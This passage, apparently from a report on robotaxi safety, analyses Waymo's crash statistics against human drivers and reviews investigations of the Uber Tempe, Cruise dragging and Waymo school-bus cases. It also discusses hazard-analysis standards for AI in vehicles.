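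Waymo replies that its figures include every crash regardless of fault, even when someone runs into a stopped Waymo. Its data are consistent with both positions. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth in the human benchmark. But Waymo had 88 of them, compared with the 169 expected from the benchmark over the same mileage. Sudden braking may be one reason this type has fallen less than most others. Cummings is more concerned about driverless lorries, because a rear-end crash at motorway speed would be far worse. None of these records covers lorries.

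She also objects that companies publish little about how often remote staff intervene. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, quotes her as saying that it is not enough to claim a car is safe without describing the "human babysitting". Waymo answers that its remote staff give the car extra information in unusual situations, and that the German auditor TÜV SÜD found the programme in line with industry practice. The crash rate includes whatever the remote staff contribute, so, like Tesla's supervised figures, it can't show how the software would perform alone or whether safety would hold if a company cut the number of staff per car.

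### Empty cars

Nobody was inside the Waymo in 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted. A human-driven car always has at least one person who can be hurt, so some of the reduction in injuries comes from Waymos driving with no one inside.

Jang measured how much empty cars contribute to the lower injury rate in driverless crashes, using crashes from all companies that involved a notable injury, a tow or an airbag. Someone was injured in 66 per cent of the human crashes and 28 per cent of the driverless ones, but the driverless figure was 44 per cent when the car had a passenger. Counting only driverless cars with passengers shrinks the gap from 37.5 to 21.8 percentage points, so empty cars account for about 42 per cent of it. That percentage applies to the gap in how often a crash injures someone, so Waymo's injury reduction doesn't necessarily shrink by the same share.

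The IIHS data can be used to estimate how much empty cars affect Waymo's crash figures. Of the 31 crashes with an empty Waymo, 25 caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 with people on board. At the occupied cars' rate, the 64 crashes would have included about 29 with an injury or an unknown outcome, instead of 21, and the reduction on that measure would have been about 66 per cent instead of about 75. The estimate is rough because cars on their way to a passenger may use different routes at different times. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and the reductions in its airbag figures are as large as those in its injury figures.

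Philip Koopman told Zipper that about half of Waymo's miles in California are without passengers. Someone who switches from a private car to a robotaxi would then cause about two miles of driving for each mile travelled. At the IIHS rate, that is 2.56 crashes per million miles with passengers, which is 37 per cent below the human rate instead of 68 per cent. The safety advantage would shrink less for someone switching from a human-driven taxi, which also drives empty between fares.

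Waymo argues that it would have to increase total driving by more than 80 per cent to cause a net increase in crashes. For the trips it replaces, the threshold is much higher, about five times as many miles.

### Easy roads and new software

Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's transport technology centre, told Zipper that comparing Waymo with human driving was "not apples to apples", because its cars had mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 mph or less. The IIHS researchers removed motorways from both sides of the comparison, but nearly half of Waymo's crashes were still on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human crashes.

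Slower traffic probably affects the severity of crashes more than their number, because it makes each crash less likely to kill. The type of road may therefore influence the figures for serious injuries more than those for all crashes. Waymo acknowledges that it can't adjust for the time of day and that none of its cities gets much snow, so its record doesn't show how its cars perform in the icy conditions in which emergency braking lost much of its benefit.

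Teoh and colleagues consider it fair to compare driverless fleets with an average that includes drunk and distracted drivers, but they caution that beating that average does not make a fleet "safe".

Software updates also make crash records harder to interpret, because a fleet may have driven its past miles with software that has since changed. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after major changes. The IIHS figures show no deterioration up to 2024. Between 2023 and 2024, Waymo's crash rate fell from 1.53 to 0.96 per million miles in Phoenix and from 2.44 to 1.41 in San Francisco, although there were too few crashes to rule out chance.

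Insurers have a formal way of deciding how far to trust a limited record. They estimate the rate for a city as

Z × the city's own rate + (1 − Z) × the average rate elsewhere,

where Z lies between 0 and 1 and grows with experience. Jang applied a version of this to 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles and found values of Z between 0.12 and 0.46 for the four cities. Even where Waymo had driven for years, the model gave more weight to the overall average than to the city's own record. For a new city, an insurer has no local record at all and must rely on experience elsewhere.

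### Other companies

Without mileage data from the other companies, it is mostly unknown whether the results extend to their fleets. Teoh and colleagues counted 50 reportable or borderline crashes for Cruise and ten for Zoox, including crashes that happened while a person was supervising the car, but couldn't calculate crash rates.

The best evidence against generalising about driverless fleets comes from San Francisco, where Waymo and Cruise operated at the same time. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* combines crash reports with mileage that the companies gave to California's regulators, and puts Waymo's crash rate below that of human ride-hail drivers and Cruise's well above it. Both companies relied on machine learning, so using AI did not by itself determine their crash rates. Cruise stopped its driverless service after a crash in October 2023.

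Jang's rear-end estimate gives a little evidence in the other direction. Excluding Waymo, the companies' vehicles rear-ended another vehicle about 14 times for every 100 times they were rear-ended, close to the 12 for all companies together. The interval runs from 0 to 45, and the estimate covers only one type of crash.

Tesla has begun running cars with no supervisor on board. In July 2026 its head of AI said that they had driven more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents", according to *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026). Even if "notable" meant police-reportable, human drivers at the IIHS rate would have averaged only 1.5 crashes over that distance, and would have had none about one time in five. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), which draws on Tesla's crash reports, concluded in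 November that the company's robotaxi crashes were growing faster than its miles. This is weak evidence from a hostile newsletter, but Tesla has not published the data that would settle the matter.

The Standing General Order covers only American roads, so it leaves out the robotaxis that companies such as Baidu run in Chinese cities. No independent comparison of those fleets with local human drivers appears to exist.

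Waymo's record shows that one company can build and run a driverless service that crashes much less often than people do on the same streets. It doesn't show how much of the difference is due to machine learning, because the cars also have lidar, remote staff and a separate layer that checks each planned path, and Waymo decides where they may drive.

### How many miles for deaths

Deaths are so rare that a fleet can have a clean record by luck. Suppose its true rate is r deaths per mile. The probability of driving n miles without a death is (1 − r)^n, which is almost exactly e^(−rn) when r is tiny. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, set this probability to 5 per cent:

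e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, after n miles without a death, we can be 95 per cent confident that the death rate is below 3/n. A fleet would therefore need about 275 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million) to show that it is no worse than the human rate Kalra and Paddock used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At the 2024 rate of 1.20, it would need 250 million. The national rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), so the required mileage doesn't change much.

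Applying the same rule to Tesla's 380,000 miles without a reportable crash gives an upper bound of 3 ÷ 0.38, or about 7.9 crashes per million miles, nearly twice the human rate.

Zipper reported in January 2026 that Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes over about 127 million miles, though they were not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, noted that this works out to one death per 64 million miles, worse than the national average of one per 80 million.

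However, the national figure counts deaths per mile on all roads, while Waymo's counts fatal crashes involving its cars. If two cars collide and one person dies, the national figure counts one death, but both cars have been in a fatal crash. In the IIHS data, which offer a closer comparison, human drivers in Waymo's cities were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or once per 45 million miles. Waymo looks better than human drivers on that measure, but two crashes are too few to show whether it is safer or more dangerous.

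By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles and had three crashes with a serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal, unless a missing police report changes the count. Human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over that distance. The rule of three gives the miles a fleet must drive without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatal crash rate is lower than that of human drivers. A fleet that has had fatal crashes must drive more miles to show this.

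| Fatal crashes so far | Number that replaces 3 | Miles needed to show a rate no worse than human drivers in Waymo's cities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 136 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 215 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 286 million |
| 3 | 7.8 | 352 million |

With two fatal crashes, Waymo would be just short of the distance it needs, and with three it would need about 80 million more miles. Another death would raise the requirement again. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). A count of fatal crashes involving Waymos includes crashes like this one, even if no driver in the Waymo's place could have avoided them.

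Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough to draw conclusions about fatal crashes alone, and Koopman has estimated that a clear comparison will take about 2 billion miles. Waymo also cites simulations of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These simulations come from the company and cover a single city, so they are weaker evidence than its road record.

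## Investigations of individual crashes and defects

Investigators can often use an automated car's recordings, company documents and interviews to work out why it hit somebody. They put the events in order and ask at each step what would have prevented the next one. A crash rate can't explain an individual crash, though it can show that a fleet hits fewer people than human drivers do.

In the United States, two federal agencies do most of this work. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the probable cause of selected accidents and recommends changes, but doesn't assign legal blame. NHTSA, the regulator, investigates possible defects and oversees recalls. A recall of a driverless fleet usually means a software update, which the cars may already have when the company files the recall paperwork.

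Investigators choose cases in which something went wrong and do not examine trips on which the same software stopped in time, so their investigations cannot establish a crash rate. Much of the evidence also comes from the company involved. Uber gave the NTSB the sensor data on its fatal crash, and Cruise paid for the two most detailed reports on its own crash.

### Six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system, with an employee at the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the software interpreted the woman.

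| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
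| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, which would have shown that she was walking steadily across the road. It then predicted a typical path for the new type of object, such as a vehicle staying in its lane. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

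The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The company expected the operator to act during the delay, but the car gave her no alert. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could not prevent it, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently with 0.2 seconds left. It hit the woman at 39 mph.

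Removing only the pause would have changed little. Uber had limited the car's deceleration to 7 metres per second squared and the rate at which deceleration could increase to 5 metres per second cubed, so the car needed 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach full braking, longer than the time left. By a rough calculation, a car that started braking at once under those limits would still have hit her at about 35 mph. But it could have stopped from 45 mph in about 42 metres under the same limits, so the crash would have been prevented by a correct prediction a little over two seconds before impact, when the car had already been detecting her for more than three seconds.

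The NTSB also concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or hit her at a lower speed. The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her last glance down began 6 seconds before impact and lasted 5 seconds. She had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, and the NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation, which fits the experiments on supervising drivers.

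Uber had made this lapse more likely. Until autumn 2017, a second employee rode in each car and took notes. Uber then gave the note-taking to the operator, with a tablet to simplify it, which let the company run more cars. A camera filmed the operators, but managers rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 people breaking the phone rule. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's recordings. Uber had no safety division and no manager whose only job was safety.

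Uber's system also switched off the Volvo's own emergency brake, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, its emergency brake prevented the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These results are a best case, because Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors.

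The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators, the woman's crossing of the road, and Arizona's lax supervision of testing.

Testing each component separately could easily have missed the fault in Uber's software, which was in the connection between classification and prediction. The system would have done well in a detection test because it detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before impact. A classification test would have revealed the errors only if it included people pushing bicycles across the road. Prediction tests often start from correct labels, which would not have caused the software to lose her earlier positions. A closed-loop test with a person crossing mid-block could have exposed the fault. Uber's operators said they routinely met such pedestrians,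 and Uber used motorised dummies to train them for these encounters.

Injury statistics would have given no warning of the fatal crash. In the 18 months before it, Uber's cars had 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode. Another vehicle hit the Uber in 33 of these, and a passer-by vandalised a stopped car in two more. In the other two, the Uber hit a bent bollard and, after the operator swerved, a parked car. The national total counts the death but doesn't record any of the causes that the NTSB found.

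### The robotaxi that moved again

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She had passed through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her. The Nissan's driver hit her, throwing her in front of the robotaxi, and fled.

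The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again and dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise (2024) published two investigations of the crash. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the technical causes. Exponent found that the car moved a second time because its software misjudged where the car had been hit. After a collision, the software either stopped the car where it was or pulled it over out of traffic, depending partly on which side had been hit. It determined the side from the last tracked position of whatever the car had struck. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors that supplied this position detected only the woman's raised leg, which was bent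 out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and pulled over.

The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane. It stopped because its software treated a difference in wheel speeds as a malfunction, and it never detected that it was dragging someone. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so apart from the map error, this was the kind of accident Leveson describes, in which a system causes harm even though its parts work as designed.

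Investigators disagree about whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her. Exponent concluded that it might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision with her. This seems inconsistent with Exponent's timeline, in which the Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. The robotaxi was then travelling at 17.6 mph, and a car braking firmly from that speed stops in just over a second. Exponent cites human reaction times of two to three seconds for unexpected hazards at night, so a human driver might not have stopped in time.

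*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses the same data to make a stronger case against the car. The car accelerated throughout the 2.6 seconds that the woman was in its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. Nearly five seconds before the robotaxi hit her, the software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the software did not account for collisions between other road users. Koopman also argues that the car should have needed approval from remote staff before moving again. The staff, contractors in Arizona, connected when the car was already pulling over.

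A component test of the collision detector would have caught the error only if it had included a person lying low in front of the car. Some Cruise staff thought it was impractical to track a pedestrian through such a crash, and used words like "insane hypothetical".

In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which covers 950 units, Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur because of the fault once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven just over five million miles in total. The benchmark that Waymo uses implies that human drivers have about 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, so the fault alone would have added between 5 and 47 per cent of the human rate. An increase at the top of that range would matter a great deal, but detecting it would take tens of millions of miles. Among all injury crashes, which are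 far more common, the fault would probably never be noticeable.

### What Cruise told regulators

The accuracy of crash records depends on the reports they are based on. By the time Cruise briefed officials on 3 October, more than 100 of its employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. The company planned to show officials a video and let them ask questions, and its staff did not mention the dragging in most of the meetings. According to Quinn Emanuel, connection problems in three meetings probably kept officials from seeing the whole video clearly.

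Cruise's written report to NHTSA that afternoon also left out the dragging, though the company sent the agency the full video the same day. Another report ten days after the crash still left it out. Anyone who counted crashes from the written reports would have learned that another driver had thrown a pedestrian into a robotaxi's path, but not that the robotaxi had then moved again and dragged the pedestrian.

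Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and a fixation on correcting news stories that had left out the Nissan, and said the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. Cruise later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise paid a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. California had suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks after the crash.

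### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began stopping for these buses and then driving on too early.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, attributes the defect to an interaction between two pieces of software. The cars had long had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was holding up the bus, and drive on.

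Waymo recorded the first known case on 22 September, when one of its cars slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove past its stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after media reports of a similar incident in Georgia. Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour the same month, and a fix was installed between 5 and 17 November. In December Waymo filed recall 25E084, covering 3,067 vehicles. The filing lists 12 police citations and no collisions.

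Waymo responded that the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said high standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better" (WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*).

The incidents continued after the recall. Austin's school district had documented 19 before it, including one in which a student was still in the road. By late January 2026 the district had documented 23, according to Education Week (2026). The Austin and Atlanta districts both asked Waymo to stop driving around schools when children were arriving and leaving.

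At least one of the later cases had a different cause. On 12 January, a Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin, and it prompted a remote assistant to say whether the bus had active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. No update to the recalled feature could have prevented that mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, lists six vehicles that passed the bus. The other five were ordinary passenger vehicles, so human drivers also break this rule.

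On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 because most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The query will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), which includes no comment from Waymo on the new inquiry.

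The fix may have lowered the rate of incidents even though most of them happened after it. Waymo's cars ran the faulty release for about two months of school time and the corrected one for up to eight. If the fleet had driven the same distance each month, the rate would have had to fall by about three-quarters for the two counts to be equal. The continuing incidents show that the fix left some causes in place. Testing Waymo's claim to be better than human drivers would require the number of stopped school buses that its cars met before and after the fix, and the same figure for human drivers.

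A test of the new prediction software alone could have shown an improvement, and the older feature had caused no such trouble before. Only a test of the two together in a scene with a stopped school bus would have revealed the fault. The test would also have needed to include the remote assistant to catch the January mistake.

The fault would not show in injury statistics, because nobody was hurt, but the absence of injuries is weak evidence that it was harmless. Claims Journal gives a total of 25 incidents for Austin and Atlanta. Under the rule of three, 25 incidents without an injury are consistent with a chance of injury as high as 3 ÷ 25, or 12 per cent, each time a car passes a bus.

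### One fault in every car

A software release can cause a whole fleet to pass stopped school buses, as Waymo's did, whereas a human driver with that habit doesn't spread it to thousands of others.

If each of 3,000 human drivers independently has a 1 per cent chance of developing a particular bad habit, about 30 will have it, and almost certainly no more than 60. If 3,000 robotaxis run the same software, and each new release has a 1 per cent chance of containing a similar fault, the average is still 30 faulty cars per release. But about 99 releases in 100 will have no fault, and the other will put it in all 3,000 cars.

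Because a single fault can be present in every car in a fleet, a good safety record is less reassuring than its mileage suggests. Driving 100 million miles on ten software releases tests the cars on many roads, but it tests the company's release process only ten times. Confidence intervals around a crash rate normally assume that crashes are independent, and a fault shared by every car breaks that assumption.

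Shared software also makes repairs faster. Waymo began its fix 44 days after the first known incident, then updated every affected car within 12 days. No government could retrain 3,000 drivers that quickly. The benefit depends on the company noticing the fault and correcting all of its causes, which NHTSA is now checking.

Another case, besides the school buses, was Waymo's 2026 recall of software that could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when NHTSA acknowledged the recall, but by 20 April every affected car had an interim update that restricted driving in bad weather.

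### A school street and a power cut

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo with no one at the wheel hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV in Santa Monica, California. Waymo reported minor injuries. The crash happened within two blocks of a primary school at drop-off time, with other children and a crossing guard nearby, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). Ullrich and colleagues used a similar scene to explain why an empty lane can be dangerous. In a crash count, this is one minor injury, but NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough for the place and time, including whether it kept to the speed limit, and what it did after the impact.

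Robotaxis can also do harm without crashing. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo's robotaxis stalled in the streets. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars normally has ten waiting for remote help and 20 staff to answer them. If traffic lights fail across a city and half the cars ask for help at once, each staff member has 25 cars to help, and most of those cars wait in the road. Stalled cars can hold up ambulances and fire engines.

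To find out whether any of the obstructions that San Francisco's fire department reported hurt anyone, an investigator would have to compare the car's position with emergency call logs and determine how the delay affected a patient or a fire.

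## What an assessment of the negative effects would have to examine

To find out how much danger AI adds, engineers have to work forwards from possible weaknesses in the software to the people they could hurt, as well as back from injuries to their causes, as crash investigators do. Nascimento and colleagues noted that the field lacked hazard analysis and ended their review with an agenda for that work.

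### What became of the 2020 agenda

An assessment would have to examine, among other things, the results of fault injection, in which engineers deliberately introduce a fault into a system and record what the car does. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), researchers gave a simulated car false perceptions while it crossed a street with traffic. Late and drifting detections raised the risk of collision.

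An assessment would also have to examine the safety envelope, a limit that simpler software enforces around a learned system. Examples include Waymo's check on each planned path and the speed rule that prevented most rear-end collisions in simulations by Gao and colleagues. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) reports on a seminar where engineers and researchers discussed the limits of this approach. A monitor can restrict the car too much, and someone has to decide which takes priority when the monitor and the learned model disagree. For some learned parts, engineers probably can't write a rule-based monitor at all. A rule can limit how fast a car approaches an obstacle, but a rule that reliably spotted pedestrians the learned detector missed would make that detector unnecessary.

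Most progress on redundancy has been in hardware, with cameras, lidar and radar backing one another up. Nascimento and colleagues also noticed that researchers used different techniques on the same perception problems, so a car could run two kinds of detector and compare their results. The seminar did not settle how to find the common causes that would make both detectors fail.

Failure analysis has made less progress. Engineers usually list each part, the ways it can fail and the effect of each failure. For a brake valve, they can work out from physics that it can leak, stick open or stick shut. The seminar's participants found no theory good enough to produce such a list for a neural network.

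Fault forecasting means estimating how many faults remain and how often they will cause problems. Cruise made such a forecast when it estimated how often its dragging fault could recur, but only after the fault had injured someone. Regulators now put more weight on monitoring cars after launch.

Researchers of human-machine collaboration have learned a good deal about drivers who supervise automation but little about remote staff. Some companies have the human back up the machine and others have the machine back up the human, and according to the review, the second approach also seemed smoother and safer. Later crash records fit that view. Emergency braking, which backs up the driver, halves rear-end crashes, while partial automation, which the driver must back up, has no clear benefit of its own.

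### Hazards with and without a fault

Suppose a robotaxi's camera software often misses people in wheelchairs. Engineers would rate the danger on three scales under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electrical and electronic faults.

| Scale | What engineers ask | Rating for hitting a wheelchair user |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How badly could someone be hurt? | S3, the worst |
| Exposure | How often does a car meet the situation? | E2, a few times a year |
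| Controllability | Could a driver or anyone else prevent the harm? | C3, the hardest to control |

Together the ratings give a level from A to D, and D requires the most rigorous engineering. S3, E2 and C3 give level B. If the engineers instead rated the risk of hitting any pedestrian, exposure would be E4, because cars encounter pedestrians on almost every trip, and the level would be D. Dividing pedestrians into groups therefore lowers the requirement for the rarest group. The standard cautions against dividing situations so finely that the level drops inappropriately, but engineers have to notice when they are doing this.

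The ratings also leave out the size of the fleet, so a weakness in 3,000 cars gets the same rating as a weakness in one. Koopman and Widen add that the standard does not explicitly require adding up the risk from all hazards, and that controllability is an awkward scale for a car with no driver.

A detector that misses wheelchairs because its training data contained too few of them has not malfunctioned, so this hazard belongs under a companion standard, ISO 21448. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, explain that the standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them. Engineers try to reduce both the known and the unknown hazardous scenarios.

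A wheelchair user seen from behind would start in the unknown hazardous group. Once a test or near miss reveals the problem, engineers look for the reason. Perhaps nobody listed wheelchair users among the people the car must recognise, which is an insufficiency of specification in the standard's terms. Or perhaps they were listed but the detector still performs badly on them, which is a performance insufficiency. Once engineers have fixed the detector and tested it, the scenario is known and no longer hazardous.

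Fixing the cause of each crash after it happens works well for common situations, but less well for the many rare ones that worry Koopman and Widen. Suppose 1,000 different situations each cause an average of one crash per billion miles, or one crash per million miles in total. After 100 million miles, a fleet has had about 100 of these crashes, from about 95 different situations. If engineers fix all 95, the crash rate falls by less than a tenth, because the other 905 remain. Fixes that also help in similar situations would do better, which is one of the main arguments for learned software.

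### Which risks belong to AI

In 2024 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. It covers requirements for training data, the performance of learned models and their monitoring throughout a vehicle's life. To reduce missed detections of wheelchair users, engineers might require a minimum number of labelled images of them from every direction, by day and night, and a maximum miss rate.

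According to *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025), the specification assumes that engineers have already analysed the safety of the whole vehicle, but it contains no method for connecting that analysis to the requirements for the AI. If that analysis omitted wheelchair users, the data requirements would probably omit them too.

Nolte and colleagues, who work at a German university and at companies including Mercedes-Benz, argue that researchers, standards bodies and regulators separate AI risks from other risks too sharply. In their example, a car passes a row of parked vehicles as a hidden pedestrian is about to step out. The car is going too fast to stop because nobody specified that hidden areas can contain people. This omission would be just as dangerous if engineers had written all the software by hand. AI mainly changes the remedy, because a learned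 system also needs hidden areas labelled in its training data.

They do accept that some risks are specific to AI, including the opaque reasoning and sensitivity to small changes that Koopman and Wagner had described. The seminar's participants gave more weight to this difference. Engineers know how faults arise in conventional hardware and software, and therefore what to test. The participants thought that without such knowledge of learned models, engineers should use them only for functions whose failure people would accept. Driverless cars have already gone well beyond that limit.

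Both positions can be right about the wheelchair example. Whatever technology they use, engineers have to decide who might be on the road, and a hand-written program that looked for two walking legs would miss wheelchair users too. But the question of whether another 5,000 images would fix the problem arises only for a learned detector.

### Commands that are unsafe in context

Accidents like Cruise's, and incidents like Waymo's with school buses, came largely from working parts and people whose actions combined badly. Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such combinations in advance. Engineers list the losses they want to prevent, then diagram who or what controls what. In a robotaxi service, managers set rules for remote staff, remote staff respond to queries from the car, and the planning software controls the brakes and steering.

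For each command, the engineers consider what would happen if it never came, came in the wrong situation, came too early or too late, lasted too long, or ended too soon. They then look for ways each dangerous case could arise.

Cruise's cars had a command to pull over after some collisions. An engineer using STPA could have identified the danger by asking when pulling over could hurt someone, without having to predict the unlikely sequence of events in San Francisco. One obvious answer is "when a person is under the car."

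That is easy to write after the crash, and in practice the method produces long lists of possible problems. It gives no probabilities, so engineers need another way to decide which ones matter most.

### Counting the risk to wheelchair users

A rough estimate multiplies together each layer of protection's chance of failure. In this example, with invented numbers, 3,000 robotaxis drive 150 million miles a year.

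| Question | Assumption | Cases left per year |
|---|---|---|
| How often does a wheelchair user cross ahead of a car? | Once every 10,000 miles | 15,000 |
| How often does the camera software miss the person throughout? | 10% | 1,500 |
| How often do the lidar and radar miss the person too? | 2% of those | 30 |
| How often does the car have no other reason to slow down, such as a red light? | Half of those | 15 |
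| How often does nobody else prevent the collision? | A third of those | 5 |

The third row matters most. If engineers trained the lidar software on the same drives, with the same shortage of wheelchairs, it might miss half of the people the camera software misses, instead of 2 per cent. The fleet would then have 125 collisions a year. Testing each sensor separately would not reveal this, because separate tests do not measure how often both miss the same person at the same moment.

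In a robotaxi, nobody on board can step in, and remote staff would not have time to. The fifth row therefore depends on the wheelchair user or a passer-by. In a supervised car, the driver might help, though not reliably, as Volvo's track tests showed.

If one collision in five killed or seriously injured the wheelchair user, there would be one death or serious injury a year under the original assumptions. Every car would share the weakness, but each would hit a wheelchair user only about once every 600 years, so no single car's record would show a pattern.

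The fleet's total crash count would not reveal a higher risk to wheelchair users. At the rate Waymo reports, 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, the fleet would have about 100 a year, and chance alone could move that number between about 80 and 120. Five more crashes would be too few to detect in that total, even if they were all collisions with wheelchair users and amounted to one in every 3,000 of their crossings. If the same cars hit other pedestrians once in 60,000 crossings, wheelchair users would face 20 times the risk.

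Official tests could miss the problem as well. Fernández Llorca and colleagues (2025), in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, warn that manufacturers could tune their systems to the standard test dummies without making those systems work for pedestrians who look different. The company has the best chance of noticing, because its cars would record about 1,470 cases a year in which the lidar or radar detected something the camera software had missed, and engineers could check what those objects were.

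### The safety case

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, requires a company to collect such evidence in a safety case. It starts with a broad claim, for example that the fleet is no more likely to hit a wheelchair user than any other pedestrian, and supports it with narrower claims, each backed by evidence.

It can take a lot of driving to show that a car's other sensors detect the wheelchair users its camera software misses. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the other sensors miss no more than 2 per cent of them, engineers need about 150 camera misses (3 ÷ 0.02), and another sensor must have found the person every time. If the camera software misses one wheelchair user in ten, engineers need recordings of about 1,500 wheelchair users. A company could stage many of these crossings on a test track, but would then have to show that they resemble real ones.

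UL 4600 also requires companies to choose measurements that would show that a claim is wrong, and to keep taking them after launch. If the other sensors began to miss 5 per cent of those people, the claim would fail even if nobody had been hurt.

The weakness of a safety case is that its author decides what it must show. Koopman and Widen point out that UL 4600 leaves the meaning of "safe" largely to that author. A company could write a long and careful case about pedestrians without mentioning wheelchairs, so its value depends heavily on whether an independent reviewer would notice such an omission.

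### What a crash rate leaves open

Crash rates can fall while injuries shift from one group of people to another, as the wheelchair example shows. Incidents can also cluster in particular places. Of the 74 robotaxi incidents that San Francisco's fire department reported, 11 happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district with some of the country's busiest emergency services.

Nascimento and colleagues wanted cars facing an unavoidable crash to minimise the expected loss of life, using estimates of each person's age, weight and physical condition. A German government ethics commission opposed choosing victims by personal characteristics, and crash data can't resolve that dispute.

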